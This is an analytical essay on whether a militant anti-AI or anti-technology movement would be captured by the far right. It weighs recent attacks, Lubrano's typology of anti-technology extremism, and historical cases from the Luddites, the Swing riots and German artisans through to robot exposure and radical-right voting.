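# Would a militant anti-technology movement be captured by the far right? The historical record and its bearing on campaigns against AI

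## What capture means and why the question is asked about AI

A militant movement against technology can start with one set of aims and end up serving somebody else's. Some people fear that a militant movement against AI would end up serving the far right. Two attacks in April 2026 made the question pressing. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and that four days later a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Unease about AI is also common among the public. An NBC News poll cited in SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows* found that 46% of registered US voters held negative views of AI.

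Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. This is worrying, but it doesn't show which politics a fearful person would adopt.

### The terms

A militant anti-technology movement consists of people, organised or loosely linked, who use or endorse sabotage or violence to stop a technology or industrial society as a whole. Most critics of AI don't fit that definition. A Lowy Institute commentary treats Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that campaign against the development of advanced AI, as expressions of real public concern. It also distinguishes extremism from Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that wants to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and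 non-violent means. Despite its radical aim, Anti-Tech Revolution isn't militant, because the definition depends on a group's methods. Researchers use the term anti-technology extremism for ideologies that justify violence to dismantle technology.

Aims also vary. Some opponents object to one machine or one building. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, wanted to protect their livelihoods (in lower case, a "luddite" is anyone accused of opposing a technology). The note under the Indianapolis councillor's doormat read "No Data Centers". Other people object to an industry, such as AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society. These differences affect whether capture is possible. A planning committee can satisfy someone who wants a data centre moved, and any party can offer to move it, but no party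 that hopes to govern can offer to end industry.

The far right comprises movements that put an ethnic or national in-group above equal citizenship. They range from radical-right parties that contest elections to groups that reject democracy. The term excludes ordinary conservatism, so a conservative's distrust of AI companies is not evidence of capture. The far right is not hostile to technology as such. The historian Jeffrey Herf coined "reactionary modernism" for the combination of modern technology with a rejection of liberal and Enlightenment politics.

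A movement is captured when its leaders, doctrine, followers or symbols come to serve another movement's aims. Each of these changes leaves evidence that a reader can check. Two movements can share an opinion for decades, or work together briefly, without either capturing the other.

| Sign | Capture | Overlap or temporary alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | People whose first loyalty is to another movement control the offices, the money or the mailing list, and the founders have left or lost their say | Speakers from two movements share a platform for one campaign and go back to separate organisations |
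| What the doctrine says | The movement's texts give a new reason for opposing the machine, such as the purity of a nation, and drop whatever conflicts with it | Two movements want the same data centre stopped, and each keeps its own reasons |
| Where followers go | Members move into the other movement's parties or groups and stay, or back it on matters unrelated to technology | Members of both attend the same protest or give a pollster the same answer |
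| Who uses the symbols | Another movement uses the name, texts or heroes for its own ends, until outsiders connect them mainly with that movement | People on several sides quote the same book, and its meaning stays much as it was |

American politics in 2026 is a clear case of overlap. According to LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026), Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made AI a major campaign topic on the left, while some in the Trump movement promote a populist AI agenda. Both groups are appealing to the same public mood, but neither has taken over the other's organisation.

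Overlap between militants and lawful protesters can be harder to interpret. In *War Against Technology* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, describes an anarchist campaign of attacks on Tesla in the spring of 2025, which ran while movements such as Tesla Takedown were protesting against Elon Musk's role in the US government. Lubrano thinks the timing blurred the line between protest and clandestine action. This is a problem for the protesters, but sharing a target in the same months is not evidence that either side changed its leaders or doctrine.

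Some of the four signs can also appear without the others. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* reports that far-right extremists treat Kaczynski as a "saint" although he rejected their white supremacism, so a movement can adopt someone as a symbol against his wishes. A movement without offices has none for a rival to take over, and where attackers act alone, a rival can hardly replace their leaders, but it can still claim the attackers as its own afterwards.

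Capture can also run in the opposite direction, with the anti-technology movement absorbing others. Combs (2025), in *Anti-tech extremism*, reports Lubrano's warning that groups with an extremist anti-technology agenda might easily co-opt elements of the far left and the far right.

### Lubrano's account

Lubrano has given the fullest account of the ideas involved. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025), a summary of his book of the same name, begins with three grievances that recur in the history of resistance to technology. The material grievance concerns jobs and trades, as with the Luddites. The ontological grievance concerns what it is to be human, and the complaint is that technology wears away people's ties to one another and to nature. This was the main complaint of the neo-Luddites of the 1980s, who broke no machines. The existential grievance is the fear that technology will destroy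 or subjugate humanity, and Lubrano places the violent current here.

Fear for humanity's survival can't fully explain extremism, since many people who have that fear do no more than write to their representatives. In an interview for The International Risk Podcast's *Episode 242*, Lubrano says that extremists are distinguished by their conviction that nobody can reform the system. Their reasoning starts from the writer Lewis Mumford's idea of the "megamachine", a single technological system whose physical parts (cables, wires), ideological part (the belief in progress) and human parts all depend on one another. On this view, nobody can keep the technology that cures cancer while discarding the technology that drops bombs, so the only remedy is to bring down the whole system. Since people are parts of the machine, violence against them starts to seem legitimate too.

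In Lubrano's scheme, belief in the megamachine comes with three others: that its enemies have a duty to preserve nature and humanity, that an apocalypse is close, and that individuals or small cells should hasten the collapse without waiting for a hierarchy to direct them. The last is a form of militant accelerationism, the view that violence should be used to speed the collapse of society. It is unrelated to wanting technology to develop faster.

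Lubrano finds this combination in three groups that would mostly loathe each other. Insurrectionary anarchists, a violent fringe of a largely peaceful movement, believe that technology enslaves people and that "techno-elites" are using it to build a "prison-society". They favour arson and sabotage and tend to avoid killing, though one of their cells shot and wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in Italy in 2012.

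Eco-extremism emerged in Mexico in 2011. Its adherents attack people and technology in the name of wild nature and reject both left and right. They want revenge on behalf of nature, do not expect to win, and regard nobody as innocent. The best-known network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined.

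Ecofascism combines the defence of nature with ethnic exclusion or authoritarian rule. Ecofascists believe that technology breaks the bond between a people and its land, and that this causes the white race to decline. They also believe that a coming racial war will cleanse society of its impurities. Their victims are mainly non-white people and those they call race traitors.

One ideology can exist in all three places because of what Lubrano calls its flexibility. The shared core provides the idea of the megamachine and the sense of urgency, while each host provides the enemy and what is worth saving, whether freedom, wild nature or a race. He also mentions a Maoist version, in which militants retreat to regions with less technology, build up their strength and then attack the centres, and he thinks religious versions are possible.

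Capture is a serious possibility because anti-technology ideas are flexible. They already fit several ideologies and can presumably fit another. But GNET distinguishes movements whose goal is to destroy technology from existing forms of extremism in which hostility to technology is an undercurrent, and this limits how much one can infer from that flexibility. Only the first kind can be captured in the full sense. A fascist who adds a page about machines to a manifesto was already a fascist, and has taken nothing from an anti-technology movement except perhaps some vocabulary.

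There is some exchange between the milieus. HSToday cites an interview in which a leader of the Individualists said the group had taken "organizational experiences" from neo-Nazi accelerationists. Capture would require the group to change its aims, not just borrow methods.

### What the evidence can carry

Lubrano works mainly from what militants write: communiqués, manuals and ideological texts, many of which they post online. He first encountered the subject in May 2019, at a meeting of perhaps a dozen people about resisting AI in an anarchist social space in Berlin. One of them could not rule out someday punching someone for wearing Google Glass. At another such space, the activists were friendly until he said he was a researcher, then asked him to leave. Militants' texts are good evidence of doctrine and symbols, but poor evidence of who reads them, who joins and where people go when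 they drift away. For a mass campaign, where followers go is the most important sign of capture.

The far-right part of the scheme, ecofascism, is also the newest. Lubrano's earlier journal article, *Stop the machines* (2021), examined only insurrectionary anarchists and radical environmentalists. In the podcast interview, he says that ecofascists for now put violence against minorities ahead of violence against technology. In some of their documents, they attribute the delay to competition with other countries, including China. Ecofascists who want their country to keep its technology until it has beaten China are doubtful allies for anyone trying to stop AI now.

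No comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, as Lubrano notes in *A Silent Escalation* (2026), and existing databases list many of the relevant cases under other headings. Researchers have often classed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Lubrano wants scholars to recode the records, which seems right, but they will have to decide what counts as an anti-technology attack. He cites the El Paso shooting, whose perpetrator complained in his manifesto that automation would probably take his dream job. Counting attacks on the basis of a passage in a manifesto would raise the far right's share of the total, while counting only attacks on technological targets would lower it. Until the records are recoded, nobody can say what proportion of anti-technology violence comes from the far right, or whether the proportion is rising.

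Most of the cases Lubrano lists for 2025 and 2026 involve anarchists, as he acknowledges. His evidence of far-right involvement is a set of attacks on 5G masts and other communications infrastructure in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, but he does not name the groups responsible.

*Beyond Misuse* builds on his framework but treats AI as a special case, and expects grievances to spread well outside the three milieus, often to people with no organisation at all. It also adds a mechanism called the "accountability gap", which arises when an automated system displaces a worker or an algorithm refuses a benefits claim, and no identifiable person decided to harm them. People then direct their anger at whoever or whatever is visible, such as an executive, a councillor or a data centre. If this is correct, any movement that offers them a culprit could take advantage of that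 anger. The article states that it offers theory and does not test hypotheses against representative data.

### Right, left or divided

Those who expect the right to benefit tend to point either to the motives of machine-breakers or to the left's neglect of AI. The blogger Sean Goedecke grants that the Luddites were not fascists, but sees in them wounded pride, a masculine elite identity and violence aimed at restoring a lost position, and argues that the same tendencies later guided many unhappy people towards fascism. Similar motives are weak evidence, though, since proud men with a grievance have joined all sorts of movements. The political careers of machine-breakers and their successors would be better evidence. On the left's neglect, Bracy's *The Critics are Right* relays Dan Kagan-Kans's view that the left, by dismissing AI as "fancy autocomplete", is ceding the subject to a populist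 right. Populists are not necessarily far right, however, and winning voters would be only a first step towards taking over militants.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects nearly the reverse in the United States, with Democrats campaigning against AI and big technology companies over jobs while Republicans are on the defensive. In *The rise of anti-tech terrorism*, a Spectator opinion piece, Bokhari (2026) blames the violence largely on fear of AI doom and on a leftism that wants to punish the rich. But Bokhari also concedes that seemingly nothing unites the attackers except hostility to technology companies, and calls the phenomenon a mood, which rather weakens this explanation.

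The European record is better support for the left-wing expectation. Anarchists claimed the arson at an AI data centre site in Meudon, France, in November 2025, and the sabotage that cut power to 45,000 Berlin homes the following January. But these people were anarchists before they took up data centres. Their attacks show that some on the far left are already militant against AI, not that the left has captured a movement that began elsewhere. Lubrano makes a related objection to the US government's focus on far-left terrorism, which is that it would miss ecofascists, eco-extremists and people with no affiliation.

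The remaining possibility is that such movements stay divided. Lubrano doubts that a single movement devoted only to fighting technology will appear in the next few years, because the milieus differ too much. Experts quoted in The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) find anti-tech extremism in many parts of the political spectrum and say recent attackers are harder to place than earlier ones. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) criticizes the category as absurdly broad because it lumps together worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. If Jacobin is right, there may be no single movement for the far right to capture.

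Division is the best description of the attacks so far. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because groups that would never share a meeting room can still share texts, targets and heroes, and a fragment can change sides without the rest. Capture could happen by six routes:

- recruitment, when people harmed by machines turn to the far right;
- shared ideas, when criticism of industrial society finds a place in fascist doctrine;
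- takeover of organisations, including by entryism, which means joining an organisation in order to turn it to another group's purposes;
- borrowing, when the far right adopts the texts and attackers of an anti-technology cause;
- conspiracy belief, when blame for a technology settles on a supposed hidden enemy;
- public reaction to violence, which may strengthen a movement's opponents or alter support for its moderates (the radical flank effect, which can be positive or negative).

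## Machine-breaking in England and where its politics went

The English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1832 are an early test of where people turn politically after losing their livelihoods to machines. As far as anyone can tell, hardly any of them ended up serving the right. Radicals, trade unionists and liberal reformers took up most of their cause. This is only mildly reassuring, because England had no far-right party for them to join.

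### The Luddites

Machine-breaking was already an old way of bargaining by the time of the Luddites. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes London silk weavers rioting against new machinery in 1675, 500 sawyers taking apart a mechanical sawmill in 1768, and a crowd near Blackburn destroying all the spinning jennies with more than 24 spindles in 1779. Workers also petitioned, and could appeal to some existing laws. A statute of 1563 let magistrates fix wages, and other acts protected apprenticeship and the woollen trade. Parliament repealed the woollen protections in 1809 and the rules on apprenticeship and wages in 1814, so the Luddites were active just as the state was withdrawing long-standing protections for workers.

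The campaign began in February 1811 in the hosiery and lace trades between Nottingham, Leicester and Derby. Bands acting in the name of a mythical Ned Ludd destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 knitting frames in at least 100 attacks. By then the stocking frame had been around for more than 200 years. The knitters objected to how some employers used it, especially to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide cloth.

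In January 1812 Yorkshire's woollen workers took up machine-breaking. Most of the anger there came from the croppers, skilled men who dressed the finished cloth. As History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* explains, shearing frames and gig mills were replacing their labour. Lancashire's cotton weavers followed in April. Horn estimates the damage from these first three outbreaks at perhaps £100,000. Thousands took part, including many whose jobs weren't directly threatened by machines. They generally spared machines they didn't regard as innovations or as a danger to employment.

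The fighting became much deadlier in April 1812. At Middleton in Lancashire, the defenders of a steam-loom factory killed five attackers and wounded eighteen. A crowd of coal miners then came back and completed the attack. At Rawfolds mill near Huddersfield, according to The Victorian Web, the owner and a few soldiers held off about 150 men and killed two of them. On 28 April, assassins killed William Horsfall, another manufacturer. By Horn's count, the Luddites and the Swing rioters of 1830 together killed two people.

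The government's response was out of all proportion to this. It sent 12,000 troops, while Wellington had started his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808 with fewer than 10,000. (Goedecke's *Blood in the datacenter* corrects the popular claim that Britain used more soldiers against the Luddites than against Napoleon.) *The Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812 and due to lapse in March 1814, replaced transportation with death as the penalty for breaking frames. Hansard records one MP objecting that the bill might take lives without stopping anybody, since witnesses had been hard to find even when the penalty was transportation. Lord Byron attacked the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, which is reproduced in History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*.

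A special court then sat at York from 2 to 12 January 1813. The official *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers the trials of 64 people. The court convicted five men for the attack on Rawfolds. It tried three men for Horsfall's murder on a Wednesday, and they were hanged that Friday. Fourteen more men were hanged on 16 January, according to Executed Today's *1813*. Horn puts the total hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty.

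Meanwhile, Gravener Henson and a committee of framework knitters had lobbied for more than five months for a bill that, by Goedecke's account, would have made employers publish their wages and restricted the shoddiest goods. It passed the Commons, but Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) recounts that the Lords rejected it in a single afternoon on 24 July 1812, with the Earl of Lauderdale complaining that it interfered in bargains between masters and workmen. Frame-breaking flared up again that winter, in 1814 and in 1816, destroying a few hundred more frames before it died out early in 1817.

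The Luddites were militant, but their aims were narrow. They wanted better piece rates, fewer "cut-ups" (stockings cut and sewn from wide knitted fabric) and some control over how machines were introduced. A government could have granted most of this without stopping industrialisation, and the House of Commons was briefly willing to try.

### Captain Swing

The next big wave of machine-breaking came from farm labourers, who were at the bottom of the rural labour market. In southern and eastern England, they earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain from its husks with a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-driven one by ten. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and riots spread across 45 counties over the following months. Farmers and parsons received threatening letters from a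 fictional "Captain Swing". Rioters burned haystacks, demanded higher wages and in some places drove out the officials who ran poor relief.

Historians' counts range from 1,475 incidents to more than 3,000. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the state carried out only 19, nine of them for machine-breaking. It transported more than 200 people to Australia and imprisoned nearly 650.

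Threshing machines were one possible cause of the riots, along with a bad harvest, enclosure of common land and the strain on poor relief. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, assembled data on 9,674 parishes and located the machines using agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

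That comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, while some other feature of a parish might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a cause of machine adoption that was otherwise unrelated to unrest, and chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay made wheat harder to grow in Britain, so parishes on clay bought fewer machines. Riots could not have changed the soil, and soil type did not predict riots before 1830.

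With controls for population, occupations and region, a parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.21 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing the second difference by the first gives an estimate of roughly 6.5 extra riots per machine. A plain regression gives less than 0.4.

The larger figure, 6.5 riots per recorded machine, relies on incomplete records. Advertisements mention a machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. If the records miss about eight in nine machines everywhere, the figure would fall to about 0.7 riots per actual machine. That is still more than twice the average of 0.3 riots per parish, and the case that machines caused unrest looks solid.

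The effect also varied with whether labourers had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work, as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they rest on the simpler method.

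### What the riots changed

The Swing riots seem to have delayed the spread of farm machines. In *Rage Against the Machines*, the working paper behind the article, Voth and Caprettini (2017) compared parishes by their distance from the nearest machine that rioters broke. Over the next two decades, a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than one where riots had occurred. In a separate sample, a parish at the average distance of 32 kilometres had a third more inventors who registered patents in the ten years after the riots than one where riots had occurred. Both results deserve less confidence than the main finding, because the published article leaves them out and distance from a riot is not random in the way that soil is. But Horn reports that historians broadly agree that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England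 in similar numbers for at least a generation. The textile workers achieved much less, with the West Country woollen trade as the main exception.

In 1831 the Whigs, a party led by aristocrats who favoured limited reform, fought an election over a bill to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more men of property. The Tories mostly opposed it. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results with earlier elections. Each additional riot nearby raised the share of seats going to Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no detectable effect, and the location of the riots does not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before the unrest peaked, as one would expect if the riots themselves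 changed votes.

The Whig and Radical share of English seats rose 13.7 percentage points between the two elections, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 points of this rise to the riots on their most cautious estimate. They describe that as about half of the rise, but it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large.

A later paper by the same two economists, Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined how MPs voted on 22 March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 to 301. It found that violence in towns had some influence on MPs, violence in the countryside had none, and petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than either. The two papers' findings can both be right, because most MPs did not live in the places that elected them, whereas the voters and patrons of a small market town could see the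 haystacks burning.

The rioters gained almost nothing from the Reform Act of 1832. It expanded the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still had no vote. The Whigs, who benefited from the fear of Captain Swing, also led the government that suppressed the riots. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said openly that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A liberal movement thus profited from the machine-breakers' violence without recruiting them or adopting their demands.

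### Where the cause went

Historians can follow few individual Luddites after 1813, which is unsurprising given that the men swore secret oaths. People usually cite Jeremiah Brandreth as the exception. The state executed him for his part in an armed rising at Pentrich in Derbyshire in June 1817. History of Information describes him as a known Luddite who had turned to political revolution, possibly with encouragement from government agents. One man's case can't establish a pattern, and the Luddites' grievances are easier to trace than the people who held them.

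Trade unions took up some of the machine-breakers' grievances. Henson, who had lobbied for the knitters in 1812, later worked for the repeal of the Combination Acts, which had outlawed unions. Parliament repealed them in 1824. After an attack on a steam factory in Coventry in 1831, British workers largely gave up machine-breaking in disputes. Strikes and unions gave them another way to fight over wages and working practices.

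Radicals also tried to claim the Swing rioters for their cause. Richard Carlile, a radical orator, went to prison for an "Address to the Insurgent Labourers", and a jury acquitted the journalist William Cobbett of inciting the rioters. Aidt and Franck doubt that such men had much influence on the riots, which spread by road from village to village and had no organised political programme. From 1838 Chartism, a mass campaign for votes for all men, gave working people a national movement of their own.

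These movements dropped the fight against machines. In *Les machines en procès*, a review of François Jarrige's history of machine-breaking, Perez describes how radicals, Chartists and socialists from the 1820s onwards told workers that machines could free them, and that the problem was who owned the machines and who made the laws. This change in what workers fought for is the closest the English record comes to capture, and the left brought it about. It was slow and fairly benign, since the workers' own campaign had already failed and the new movements did want to improve workers' lives.

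The right's one serious offer to workers was factory reform. From 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward living near Huddersfield, where the croppers had been active, campaigned against child labour in the mills. Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley, also Tories, took the demand for a ten-hour day to Parliament. In 1831 Oastler and a group of radical Huddersfield workers agreed to put party differences aside, and the workers' "short-time committees" supplied much of the movement's strength. In 1847 the movement won a ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile mills.

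Oastler and his working-class supporters were allies, but he didn't capture their politics. He stood for church, crown and a paternal social order, and opposed votes for all men, while many of them became Chartists. He was also a conservative with no programme of ethnic exclusion, so he can't be treated as equivalent to the far right. Still, the factory movement shows that workers with grievances against the mills would follow Tories who took those grievances seriously.

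### France

Machine-breaking was less common in eighteenth-century France than in England, and the largest French outbreak coincided with the Revolution of 1789. Horn argues that this timing made it more effective than in England. English manufacturers could count on troops, whereas French manufacturers had seen crowds bring down a regime and were more cautious about installing machines.

Resistance to machinery in the French city of Saint-Étienne was also partly xenophobic. Between 1785 and 1789, workers there intervened at least seven times to stop new machinery and to expel the Swiss, Belgian and German workers who had brought new techniques. The city government backed the metalworkers when they drove out two men from Liège.

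By 1848 the French left had little patience with attacks on machines or calls to ban them. On 28 February, as officials proclaimed the new Republic in the hosiery town of Romilly-sur-Seine, a crowd destroyed nearly a hundred circular knitting machines. Jarrige (2009), in *Dire le refus des machines*, thinks the attackers believed that a republic promising the right to work would naturally get rid of the machines. He also studied some forty petitions from that year asking for bans or limits on machinery. The republican press disagreed. *L'Atelier* told its readers not to break machines, and *La Réforme* called machines a revolutionary and democratic force that the people would be mad to destroy. The socialist Louis Blanc blamed the economic system for the misery that followed a new invention. Jarrige thinks it was becoming almost impossible to call publicly for a ban.

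Some opponents of machines therefore had no place on the left. Perez notes that French ultra-royalists and social Catholics, like some English Tories, had their own ambivalent criticisms of industry. A right-wing movement that wanted to recruit opponents of machines would already have had a few arguments to use.

### A labour movement or a lost elite

The dispute over Luddite politics matters because each side's view implies a different political successor. Brian Merchant, whose *Blood in the Machine* is the best-known recent book on the subject, says in Korn Ferry's *The Original Luddites* (2025) that the Luddites were protesting for "autonomy, control, and freedom". In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson argued that machine-breaking played a large part in the growth of working-class politics and that there was a real chance of revolution in these years. Horn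 reports that most historians since Thompson have disagreed with him about the chance of revolution. If Merchant and Thompson are broadly right about the movement's character, unions and Chartism were its natural successors.

Goedecke thinks this is too flattering. He describes the Luddites as craftsmen with seven-year apprenticeships who had been able to work short weeks when they chose, and who were losing their position to women, children and untrained men. His best evidence in *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past* is a threatening letter from Kevin Binfield's collection *Writings of the Luddites*. The writers appeal to their duty "as men, as husbands and as fathers", abuse the women in a workshop, and tell the owners to "discharge the bitches and take men into your employ again". Goedecke adds that Luddites went round knitting shops stopping women from working, and that Merchant's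 case that the movement was pro-feminist rests on such things as wives providing food for meetings.

Goedecke is right about the letter. It is ugly, and admirers of the Luddites should stop leaving out this side of them. But one anonymous letter is weak evidence for the motives of thousands of people, and the coal miners who went back to Middleton had no status as cloth workers to defend. Goedecke himself accepts that the movement had broad support outside the trade.

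Women resisted machines too. Horn cites the historian Maxine Berg, who argues that the displacement of women's work was a crucial source of hostility to machinery in the 1730s and 1770s. In Leeds in August 1812, a "Lady Ludd" led women and boys in a riot over food prices. In 1848, Parisian women who cut rabbit fur for a living petitioned the government because machines had reduced their earnings from 10 or 12 francs a week to less than one franc a day.

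The Swing riots fit the lost-status reading even less well. The rioters were landless labourers hired by the day or the week, not an elite, yet they produced the largest wave of unrest in English history. Caprettini and Voth found the strongest effects where people had lost the commons and had no other work nearby, which suggests that poverty and a lack of alternatives mattered more than lost status.

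The Luddites could be both a labour movement and a club for men, since many nineteenth-century craft unions shut women out and were still labour organisations. Their attitude to women workers is therefore a poor guide to which party they would have joined. Resentment of outsiders is a more worrying sign, because a nationalist party could have exploited it. Some historians argue that the Swing riots were often aimed at Irish migrant labourers, and Saint-Étienne's workers expelled foreigners.

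### How much the absence of capture proves

England had no mass parties in 1812 or 1830, and labourers had no votes for a party to win. Aidt and Franck note that the Whigs never sought farm workers' support, before or after the Reform Act. Popular loyalism did exist, in the form of "Church and King" mobs and patriotic militias of property owners, but the government used those militias against popular protest. The people in power were hanging machine-breakers, with the agreement of both Whigs and Tories, so Luddites had little reason to join them.

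The English record fits two explanations. Something in the machine-breakers' outlook, such as their hostility to employers or their habit of acting together, may have made them poor recruits for the right, or the right may not have wanted them. The factory movement comes closest to a test, and it counts somewhat against the first explanation, because when Tories did make an offer, many workers accepted it without giving up their own politics.

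The record does count against the stronger claim that breaking machines or losing a trade pushes people rightwards by itself. Two large waves of machine-breaking in twenty years produced no reactionary movement. Evidence of what happens when the right actively competes for such people comes from later cases, beginning with the German artisans.

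## When people harmed by machines turn to the right

Unlike the English machine-breakers, Germany's master artisans had votes, and several parties competed for those votes. The artisans drifted to the right after 1873, and their case is the classic example of a pattern that political scientists now look for among factory and office workers. In this pattern, a machine lowers people's income or standing, and the parties they usually support offer no remedy they want. A party of the right then promises to protect them and tells them whom to blame. The right can lose these people at any point, for instance if their trade recovers or a union makes them a better offer first.

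### The German master artisans

A master artisan owned a workshop, such as a bakery or a shoemaker's, and often employed journeymen and trained apprentices. Guilds had once decided who could open one. The North German Confederation abolished the last of the guilds' regulatory powers in 1869, and the new German Empire extended this to the whole country in 1871. A long depression began in 1873. Like the English textile workers about sixty years earlier, the artisans lost their legal protection just as the factories were growing.

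McKitrick's *From Zünfte to Nazism*, a history of the German crafts up to 1939 (the *Zünfte* were the guilds), shows that industry affected the trades unevenly. Bakers, butchers and barbers prospered as cities grew. Factories took over nearly all the production of textiles, shoes, pottery and soap, and the surviving masters in those trades lived on luxury orders or on repairs, which usually paid less. Builders and metalworkers often found work alongside industry, for example by installing factory-made heating and plumbing. Fear of industry was spread more evenly across the trades than the harm it did. Marx and Engels had predicted in 1848 that small tradesmen would sink into the proletariat, and non-Marxist economists were only somewhat less gloomy.

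Volkov (1978), in *The Rise of Popular Antimodernism in Germany*, argues that the master artisans' political outlook changed decisively between 1873 and the late 1890s, as they came to feel socially isolated and politically homeless. They had generally backed the liberals, who opposed the economic protection they wanted. The Social Democrats held as doctrine that small proprietors like them were doomed. The Conservatives shared their nostalgia and fear of socialism, but refused any demand that conflicted with the interests of landowners or industry.

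In the 1880s many masters took up antisemitism. They couldn't attack capitalism itself without calling into question their own position as owners and employers, so they blamed "Jewish capitalism" instead. Gellately (1970), in *The Emergence of Political Anti-Semitism in Germany*, describes a wider version of this pattern, in which political antisemitism drew its first supporters from groups that industrialisation, depression and liberal legislation had hurt at the same time, and its propagandists blamed Jews for all three. When the antisemitic parties declined in the 1890s, the masters moved closer to the Conservatives.

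The artisans' demands were fairly modest. In *The Old Mittelstand 1890–1939* (1992), von Saldern quotes a Cologne artisan who in 1892 called the return of compulsory proof of qualification "always the most important issue". (The old *Mittelstand* was the middle class of small owners.) An 1897 law let the crafts set up their own chambers and make guild membership compulsory where a majority of masters voted for it. A 1908 law allowed only licensed masters to train apprentices. Neither law banned any machine, and after 1900 many workshops bought electric motors. The masters resented industry, but they were a trade lobby, much of it antisemitic, rather than a militant anti-technology movement.

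### From the workshops to the Nazi vote

In Volkov's view, a change in these years helped attract part of the German population to "prefascist ideas". Later votes seem to support this. According to McKitrick, artisans were overrepresented in the Nazi movement from the beginning, and nearly all historians place them, along with small farmers and shopkeepers, at the core of its support before 1933.

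Scholars disagree about how much that explains. In the 1950s the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset treated Nazism as a revolt of the lower middle class, which he thought was bound to resent big industry for making its members redundant. Later research on voters has largely overturned this view by showing that white-collar workers, civil servants, some of the upper middle class and many manual workers also supported the Nazis. Other historians think earlier scholars exaggerated artisans' hostility to industry, since many master artisans wanted to modernise.

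The artisans also took a very indirect path to Hitler. In 1919 many Protestant masters voted for the left-liberal German Democratic Party, partly as a counterweight to the Social Democrats. In 1920 many switched to a more right-wing liberal party, and in May 1924 a substantial number voted for the conservative nationalists or the Nazis. They then tried a series of splinter parties before turning to the Nazis in the two elections of 1932. They would hardly have voted for liberal democrats in 1919 if mechanization had determined their politics by 1896.

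By then they had suffered in other ways too. The hyperinflation of the early 1920s wiped out their savings, and the return to stable money left them short of credit. During the Depression their incomes fell by half in four years, from an index of 100 in 1928 to 86 in 1930, 69 in 1931 and 50 in 1932. More of them feared bankruptcy than went bankrupt, as in the 1870s. In a northern town studied by the historian William Allen, only a few marginal workshops had failed by 1932, but the guild masters were already condemning capitalism and expecting ruin.

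Artisans who faced the same machines made different political choices. Catholic masters mostly stayed with the Catholic Centre Party in the 1920s, though that party was itself moving right. Some masters had gone left much earlier. Volkov estimates that master artisans and their families made up about 5% of Germany's population in 1895, yet independent producers were 8.6% of the Social Democrats' members in Nuremberg. One city proves little, but the figure suggests that the move to the right was not automatic. The German case shows that people harmed by machines can turn to the right. It is much weaker evidence that machines caused the turn, rather than inflation, the Depression and the lack of an acceptable alternative.

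The Nazis then took over the artisans' organisations in something close to a textbook case of capture. In early 1933 Nazi artisans joined in boycotts and attacks on department stores, consumer cooperatives and Jewish-owned businesses. By the summer the regime had stopped these unauthorised actions and dissolved the group that led them. It made guild membership compulsory and replaced elected guild leaders with loyal appointees. In 1935 it granted the masters' oldest wish, a rule that only a qualified master could open a workshop. But it left the department stores open and did not intend to protect unproductive workshops. The takeover met little resistance because so many members already sympathised with the party, but it happened only after the party controlled the state.

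### Robots and the radical right

Modern researchers can measure machines and votes far better than historians of the artisans could. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) used official district election results and surveys of individual voters from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It found that greater exposure to industrial robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties.

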